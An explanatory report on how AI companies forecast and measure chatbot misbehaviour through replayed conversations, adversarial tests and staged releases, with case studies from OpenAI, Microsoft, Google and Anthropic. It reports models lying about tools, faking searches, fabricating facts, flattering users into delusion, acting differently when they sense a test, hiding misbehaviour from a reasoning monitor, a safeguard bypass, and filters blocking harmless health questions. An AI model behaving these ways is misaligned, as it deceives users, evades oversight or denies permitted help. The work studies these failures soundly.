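Suppose a company reports that 400 experts found no way to make its chatbot encourage a delusion. That result alone supports the claim that the failure is hard to find in that version of the model for people with those skills and that much time. If the same experts had quickly produced the failure in a model known to have it, the company could also claim that its chatbot probably doesn't share that weakness. To put a numerical limit on the failure rate, it would need independent tests drawn from a defined set of situations, and the limit would apply only to that set.

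We need evidence that the tests represent real use before we can conclude from them that the public will rarely see the failure. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The real messages came mostly from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers type. But a perfect score on them doesn't set an upper limit on failures among ordinary users. Replaying real conversations can provide some of the missing evidence.

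A test that finds no failures doesn't support the claim that a failure can't happen. When even one failure would be catastrophic and the plausible failure rate is too low for any affordable test to detect, Kaur recommends that the company say so and name the other evidence it is relying on.

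## Predicting failure rates from real conversations

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by replaying users' past conversations through it, a method it calls deployment simulation.

### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues, who tested the method at OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep the conversation up to each message and delete everything after it, including the current model's reply.
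2. Have the new model write the missing reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader, which is another language model, check each reply for every behaviour on the list. The share that it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

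Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for a wedding speech, read the draft and asked for a funnier ending. GPT-5.4 would receive both of the user's messages and GPT-5.2's draft, and write the next reply.

The forecast and the later check use the same grader, so they share its mistakes. If the grader misses half of all bad replies, it will do so both before and after release. The forecast will then look accurate, although both figures are half what they should be.

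Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that took place between August 2025 and March 2026 and involved four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate or unsafe help with suicide, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

The researchers registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April 2026, after the release but a day before they looked at the results. They therefore made the new forecasts without knowing the outcome, but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

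### Which behaviours would become more common

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a fixed set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). With smaller changes included, the replay was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

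Extremism accounts for much of the gap. The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and three of those concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. In the other ten cases, the replay was right nine times and the prompts were right seven times.

These prompts are only a proxy for adversarial testing, because they are a fixed set of old messages, while a live red-teamer adapts the next attack to the new model's replies. Williams and colleagues didn't ask red-teamers for forecasts, so the 54% doesn't measure how well red-teamers predict ordinary use.

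### How common each behaviour would be

Forecasting an exact rate was harder. The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4, followed by three of the worst, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
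| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast would have been a valuable warning, because GPT-5.4 lied about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. The forecast for emotional reliance would have been falsely reassuring, because it was slightly below GPT-5.2's real rate, and GPT-5.4's real rate was two and a half times GPT-5.2's. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, was 21 times too low.

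OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7.

But new models often behave much like old ones, so a company could do nearly as well by assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). On a logarithmic scale, the replay's forecasts had a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates. Repeating GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87, because some behaviours, such as harassment, are always more common than others, such as extremism.

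Williams and colleagues point out that the replay predicted rates better than an assumption of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and for only three of the other nine. However, an assumption of no change is bound to do better where rates changed little, and nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be. A company would want to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. The forecasts implied that the rates of five behaviours would at least double or halve from GPT-5.2's real rates. Three moved in the predicted direction, while fabricated facts and calculator hacking rose instead of falling.

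The replay was better at predicting the direction of change partly because Williams and colleagues compared replays of the new and old models. An error that affects both replays equally cancels out in that comparison, but it remains in a forecast of the rate itself.

Williams and colleagues report that, after seeing the results, they found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. Correcting these mistakes made the replay look worse. The corrected forecasts still beat rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of forbidden content (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because the corrections came after the results. The forecasts they registered before release didn't significantly beat either alternative.

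The automated search for unlisted behaviours has had one success, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The search would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the search would find rarer behaviours.

### Whether the simulation matches the product

A replay can mispredict failure rates because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because the new model's users send different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Since the model and the messages were unchanged, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. Such differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead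 of 21.

They suspect the main fault was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. A company can look for such faults before a release by replaying conversations with its current model and comparing the resulting failure rates with the real ones, which it already knows.

Tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one task, and the files and web pages it needs may have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the company is trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another language model generate the tools' responses. A judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time when this model had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when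 the model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the model's system card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, a fall of 53%.

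There are two reasons to be cautious about that figure. The first is that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The fall was still about 57% when tasks where either model showed such awareness were excluded. The second reason, which is harder to rule out, is that the monitor judged Astra partly by its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Some of the fall could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

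Tests that replayed ordinary chats were much harder for GPT-5.2 to recognize. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real ones, compared with nearly all of the conventional tests.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private records, but they can use WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent records. The WildChat forecasts ranked the better of two models first 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

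*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The average error was roughly threefold, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11. With WildChat data, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the real rate, even though the original conversations can't have contained it.

The forecasts were weakest for six behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours, though a few very large errors probably account for most of that gap, since many forecasts were within a factor of 11. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024. In about two-thirds of the sample, the user sent no more than two messages, and in 3% of the sample the user sent only a greeting. Conversations like these give a model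 few chances to misreport a long piece of work.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations through 15 models from four companies and had a GPT-5.4 judge look for any misbehaviour. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that writes artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The rankings were almost identical for the 11 models in both tests (a rank correlation of 0.97).

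This suggests that an adversarial test can rank models correctly for ordinary use even if its failure rates are far too high. But both sets of scores followed a similar trend over time, which would produce some agreement by itself. Sheahan and Carroll also suspect that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as following instructions too readily. If so, the agreement is only weak evidence that the test ranks models correctly on rare and serious behaviour.

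### Hard tests and the change in real use

After its October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI reported larger improvements on its hard tests for delusions and emotional reliance than in real use. The clearest comparison is the share of bad replies that remained after the update. For the hard tests, this is October's failure rate divided by August's, and for real use, it is 100% minus the estimated percentage drop in bad replies.

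| Subject | Hard-test failures, August | Hard-test failures, October | Bad replies left, hard test | Bad replies left, real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 72.7% | 7.4% | 10% | 35% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | 5% | about 20% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 39% | 35% |

Suppose users with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania had been getting 100 bad replies a day before the update. The hard test results would imply about 10 a day afterwards, while OpenAI's estimate for real use implies 35. For emotional reliance, the hard test would have understated the number of remaining bad replies by a factor of about four.

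The suicide test came much closer to the improvement seen in real use, but this may be luck. OpenAI's addendum to the system card also gives results for two narrower tests, on self-harm intent and self-harm instructions, where 53% and 56% of failures remained. Either test would have understated the improvement.

Two of the tests may have been so optimistic because OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. The tests therefore contain the old model's weak spots but not necessarily the new one's. For example, the old model might give 100 bad replies, each to a different kind of message. The new model might fix 90 of these but give 25 bad replies to messages that the old one handled well. A test made from the old failures would show a 90% fall in bad replies, from 100 to 10, but users would see a 65% fall, from 100 to 35. Replaying ordinary conversations could catch the 25 new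 failures because it doesn't select messages by how the old model handled them.

These comparisons have serious limits:

- OpenAI published no margins of error for the falls in real use, and conversations this rare are hard to measure.
- The hard tests measured the model alone, while the estimate for suicide covers a period when OpenAI was also adding other safeguards.
- The tests checked for forbidden content, but the estimates for real use counted any reply that fell short of the desired behaviour.
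- OpenAI used the same detailed guidelines to teach the model and to measure its progress, so some of the improvement could be specific to those guidelines.

Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 replies found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones than with GPT-4o. Because the baseline is GPT-4o rather than the August model, these figures can't show which of the others is right.

Tests seem to predict a change better when their messages resemble the ones people send, as in the replay studies and OpenAI's fairly accurate test of sycophancy in GPT-5.

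### Users who respond to the new model

Replaying recorded messages to a new model misses how users would change their messages in response to it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how this could reverse a comparison between two models. In its invented example, 100 users of each model start by asking for a routine e-mail. Those who get an excellent draft then try something difficult, such as raising a concern about their team's direction. Those who get a merely usable draft ask for another routine e-mail, and the rest give up.

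| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable replies to routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Excellent replies to routine requests | 10% | 80% |
| Usable replies to difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests that are routine | 80 | 10 |
| Second requests that are difficult | 10 | 80 |
| Usable replies to second requests | 83% | 72% |

The new model is at least as good as the old one at both kinds of request, so it would do better if the same messages were replayed through both models. But the old model would do better in an A/B test, which gives each model to randomly chosen users and compares the results, because the new model's users attempt harder things. The same could happen with safety. If a new model answers everyday health questions impressively, people may start asking it about dangerous combinations of medicines, and the number of harmful replies could rise even though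 the new model is safer on every question.

Li proves that the two methods will agree if the new model's advantage on the same messages outweighs the change in what people ask. A company could use past releases to estimate how much people's requests usually change, and run a live trial when the advantage is too small to guarantee that the methods agree.

People seem to change how they word requests when they switch to a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. Most users settled into habits of phrasing within a few conversations, but moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 led them to experiment again. The logs show how people worded requests but don't measure how much they trusted the answers.

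For GPT-5.4, changes in users' messages had a modest effect on failure rates, accounting for errors of no more than about 2.5-fold. But GPT-5.4 was a fairly small step from GPT-5.2, and the measurements covered only the second and third weeks after release, so they can't show what people do after six months with a model or after a much larger jump in ability.

### Conversations that aren't in the records

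If a company gives its chatbot control of users' bank accounts for the first time, the old records contain no requests to move money, so replaying more of them won't help predict how often the chatbot will mishandle such requests. Williams and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that the method will keep working after a sudden, large change in what a model can do.

The records also leave out some existing uses. OpenAI excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats and users who don't allow it to train on their data. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects that worry a safety team, such as suicide or crime.

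Rare and severe misuse is a larger gap, because OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a product that handles a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times daily. *PosteriorBench* (2026) also points out that a released model receives more varied messages than any test contains, so a behaviour that never appeared in testing can appear after release.

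Attackers also pose a problem because they adapt to the model they are attacking. Someone trying to jailbreak GPT-5.2 wrote their next message in response to its last refusal, so replaying that message through GPT-5.4 doesn't show what they would have tried against GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to red teaming rather than a replacement.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. The company can do this because it knows how much more often it picked those conversations. Expert testers could help pick them, but still couldn't supply messages for uses that don't exist yet.

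A replay also ends with the model's reply, so it can't measure what the user does next. It would miss people who settle on a wrong answer after the chatbot has named a relevant condition, as many did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

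## What staged releases have revealed

A release shows what people do after they read a reply, which replaying recorded conversations cannot show. Companies therefore often release a new system to a small group first and then to larger ones, so they can stop or change it between stages. This protects later users only if the early group runs into the problems that later users would have, and if the company takes those problems seriously.

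### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined many small training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked like an improvement by itself. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

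OpenAI A/B tested a handful of the many candidate versions of ChatGPT its engineers had made, and the winner was one that staff called HH. Four of the more than 40 current and former employees the New York Times interviewed said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it every day (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

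Before the launch, OpenAI had this evidence about the update:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to go on to the A/B test |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it |
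| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI also used red teaming only for its most advanced models and risky new features, so it may not have red-teamed a personality update.

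Accounts of the hands-on testing differ. OpenAI writes that the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team never raised its concern in the formal review, but the second describes a much more specific warning.

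OpenAI decided to launch because the users who had tried HH liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained straight away about its absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

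The quick rollback didn't end the problem. The restored version, GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other leaders had received e-mails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of distress in conversations. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases don't show what the chatbot caused, and some may not have involved GG. But they suggest that a weekend of public complaints led OpenAI to remove the most obviously sycophantic version while a subtler form of the same behaviour stayed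 in use.

### What the testers and the users knew

Some of the experts noticed the problem before launch, and the ordinary users in the A/B test didn't report it, so this episode doesn't show that experts miss what users find. It also doesn't show that experts know best, because the testers didn't all have the same concern and OpenAI's own specialists had chosen a set of tests that left out sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that the tone team objected to GG.

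Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' impressions (Willison, 2025). He may well be right about the HH update. But whether testers' impressions should generally take priority depends on their track record, including how often they felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. OpenAI's account doesn't include that record.

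The users also seem to disagree with one another, but this may partly reflect how many more people a release reaches than a test. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 dislikes a new version enough to complain in public. An A/B test with 10,000 people would produce about one complaint, which is easy to overlook. A release to 100 million would produce about 10,000, and those users could compare screenshots. Most users may still have liked HH, since the objections came from the most vocal ones.

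Later that year, users complained about the opposite fault. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some people said it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company that only followed user feedback would have made its chatbot less flattering in April and more flattering in the autumn.

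OpenAI also had a much earlier warning. In 2020, an app called Replika used the company's language model to provide AI friends, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

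Testers can reveal a risk through their own behavior, even if they don't report it. When outside red-teamers tried ChatGPT's new voice mode in 2024, they thanked the chatbot more often than before, and some told it "I'll miss you" at the end. This was a better clue to how users might behave than a verdict on whether the replies were acceptable, and it helped lead to the four-week trial with MIT.

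### GPT-2, released by size

OpenAI's first staged release was GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text it was given. Because OpenAI was concerned about misuse, it published four versions during 2019, starting with the smallest, while research partners studied the risks. Each stage released a larger model rather than giving more people access to the same one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between versions gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

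One group of partners, at Cornell University, asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The version with 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 6.07 out of 10, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full version. However, partners also showed that people could retrain GPT-2 for misuse. OpenAI could use the credibility scores to estimate how readers would react to a fake article, but not how many people would want to write one.

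When OpenAI released the third version of GPT-2, it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of that version could change its plan. It released the full model a few months later, so presumably it saw nothing bad enough to stop the release. That doesn't show whether the delay prevented any harm, since there was no immediate full release of GPT-2 to compare it with. By the third stage, more than five other groups had replicated the model, and OpenAI couldn't recall versions that people had already downloaded. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process in MIT Technology Review but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

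### A million people on Bing Chat's preview

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine and let people in from a waiting list. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of ratings for the AI answers were a thumbs-up. It also said that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could repeat itself or answer in a tone its designers hadn't intended. The post added that this took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it".

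Microsoft's Bing chatbot made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations, and Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot was also declining questions it would have answered a week earlier. By then the preview was already large. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*, more than a million people in 169 countries had come off the waiting list within two weeks.

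Microsoft's preview worked fairly well as a safety measure, because the company found a serious fault and changed the product before opening it more widely in May. Microsoft also learned that people would chat with a search engine for entertainment, which it hadn't fully foreseen, and a few conversations lasted two hours. But a red-teamer told to keep chatting for two hours could also have found the fault, so finding it didn't require a million people.

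Microsoft's guess that most people wouldn't run into the problem can't be checked against the later stage, because the product had changed by the time more users joined in May. The same difficulty arises whenever a company changes its product in response to what an early group finds.

### AI Overviews and the rocks

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results. They were first offered in Search Labs, an experiment that people had to opt into, as Google's *"AI Overviews and more" in Search Labs* explains. Google moved the feature into general search in May 2024. Reid (2024) wrote in *Generative AI in Search* that people had already used it billions of times and were more satisfied with their results, and that hundreds of millions of people would have it that week.

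Google said it had tested the product thoroughly, using red teams, samples of typical searches and trials on a share of live search traffic as well as the volunteers. Within days, users were sharing answers that recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza or treated whether to eat rocks as a serious question. Gizmodo's *Google Search Is Now a Giant Hallucination* reported seeing the pizza advice firsthand, along with an overview suggesting that Barack Obama was Muslim.

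*AI Overviews*, Google's explanation of what went wrong, says that practically nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread. Almost the only web page on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished, and the system was designed to rely on top search results. Other bad answers came from sarcastic posts in discussion forums. Some people had also typed nonsense, apparently hoping for a bad answer, and many of the screenshots were fake.

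The earlier stages could have been accurate about typical searches and still missed these failures, because even billions of uses won't reveal a bad answer to a question nobody asks. The launch also changed the mix of questions, as people who had seen one ridiculous answer went looking for others, in effect red-teaming the product.

Google reported that AI Overviews broke its content policies on fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries. This figure doesn't count answers that are wrong without being harmful or obscene. It also doesn't show how many people saw each violation, since thousands may type the same query.

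The errors that became famous were probably not the most harmful ones. People share an answer about eating rocks because they can see at once that it is wrong. If an AI overview had given a plausible but wrong dose for a medicine, most readers wouldn't have noticed. Public complaints are therefore a poor way to find convincing mistakes, though they work well for embarrassing ones.

### From Mythos to Fable 5

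In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The organisations used the model to look for weaknesses in their own software, as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations to join.

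A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Less than three months earlier, the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The public version, Claude Fable 5, had filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

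The partners' work showed how capable the model was but not how well Fable 5's filters would resist jailbreaks, so Anthropic tested the filters separately. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug-bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and got no harmful answers to single requests.

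Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Fable 5 returned on 1 July under what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a fragile truce.

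Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor. It got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the bypass doesn't contradict the pre-launch results, which concerned universal jailbreaks and never ruled out narrower methods. By the end of June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak.

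This failure was also found by experts rather than the public. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so one skilled team had found something that others had missed. Ordinary users ran into filters that blocked harmless requests. Anthropic had expected this, and had said that the safeguards would be triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

An average like that can hide a group for whom the product hardly works. Suppose 3% of sessions are about biology or health and the filters redirect nearly all of them. The overall redirection rate would be only about 3%, but someone asking about a blood test would almost never get an answer from Fable 5. Anthropic did launch the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these redirections by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mainly to help people with everyday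 questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. The filter Anthropic added to stop Amazon's method also flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one.

*Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that releasing in stages would do little more to prevent misuse if a company did everything else well, from finding dangerous capabilities to monitoring for jailbreaks. It adds that probably no company does. The argument doesn't extend to harm without an attacker, because Google could have had perfect protection against misuse and still not have known what people would ask about rocks.

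### Why early users mislead

The members of most of these early groups had chosen to join. Bing Chat's early users had signed up on a waiting list, Search Labs users had switched on an experiment, and the Glasswing partners wanted to secure their software. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI proposed an "alpha" phase for people interested in giving direct feedback. These testers would probably be more patient with faults than most users, and better at describing them.

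People who join a preview also know that the product is unfinished. If they check its answers more carefully than the public does, a company could count every bad reply correctly and still underestimate the harm. The hypothetical chatbot might give bad advice about combining two medicines equally often in a preview and after release. If 5% of the preview's users acted on the advice but 20% of the public did, the company would underestimate the harm by a factor of four.

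Early users can also make a problem look more common than it will be among ordinary users. An enthusiast who spends two hours provoking Bing Chat will see more strange behaviour than someone looking up a train time. There is no standard correction for this. A company can give more weight to under-represented groups, but only for differences it has measured, such as age or country. To adjust for curiosity or loneliness, it would have to measure those too.

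Early stages are also usually short. Microsoft published its first findings on Bing Chat after seven days, too soon to see the kind of change that appeared over four weeks in the British trial of warm and cold chatbots.

### What randomisation fixes

A company can avoid relying on volunteers by picking users at random. It should also assign the versions at random, so that the two groups are alike on average and any large difference between them comes from the version they used. If it assigns versions at random among people who signed up for a preview, the comparison is fair but applies only to people like them.

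Neither step helps if the company measures the wrong thing. A representative user may like a harmful reply, as many people in the sycophancy experiments did. OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings both to train HH and to judge it. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and an A/B test that counts the same ratings will record an improvement.

The daily return rate is just as ambiguous, because a company can't tell from it alone whether users find a product useful or have become dependent on it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company pays attention to whether users come back "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

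Rare harms need far larger tests than preferences do. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level:

| Change the company wants to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Share of users who approve rises from 50% to 52% | about 9,800 |
| Share of users who come to serious harm doubles, from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |

With 9,800 people in each group, the company would expect about one case of serious harm with the old version and two with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The same test would usually detect the small rise in approval but miss the rise in harm.

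A/B tests also assume that the version one person gets doesn't affect anyone else. This assumption fails when users share what they find. While only a few people have a new version, users might not yet have published a jailbreak for it or made a game of getting it to say something silly.

OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by changing what it measures. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people tire of, but not with a user who stays satisfied while losing touch with friends. To detect such cases, OpenAI would have to ask users about their lives weeks later, or have clinicians read a random sample of conversations.

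OpenAI also promised to treat problems with deception or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test results look good. This gives testers' impressions more weight, so it matters more how often those impressions are right.

### The failures that nobody sees

Bing Chat's preview, AI Overviews and the GPT-4o update are well known because something went wrong. Updates that caused no trouble get little attention, whatever the testers thought of them, and this can badly distort how good the testers seem. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, with these invented results if it released them all:

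| | Would go badly | Would go well |
|---|---|---|
| Testers uneasy | 4 | 16 |
| Testers satisfied | 1 | 79 |

Suppose testers warn about 20 updates, of which four would cause failures and 16 are false alarms, and they miss a fifth failure. If the company ignores the warnings, the public sees all five failures. Journalists discover that the testers predicted four of them, and the testers look almost infallible despite their false alarms. If the company holds back every update the testers warned about, the public sees only the failure they missed, so they look useless even though they prevented the other four.

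Whether the company should listen depends on how much worse a bad update is than a delayed good one. With these numbers, it would delay four harmless updates for every harmful one it stopped. That would be too much delay just to avoid some silly jokes about cereal, but it would be justified to avoid a version that encourages delusions.

In real cases, the top row of the table is mostly unknown. If a company shelves a model because it gave deceptive answers too often in tests, shelving it may spare users a good deal of harm, or such answers may be rare outside the tests. The company could replay old conversations through the shelved model to estimate how often it would have given such answers, but no one can check the estimate against real use because the public never used the model.
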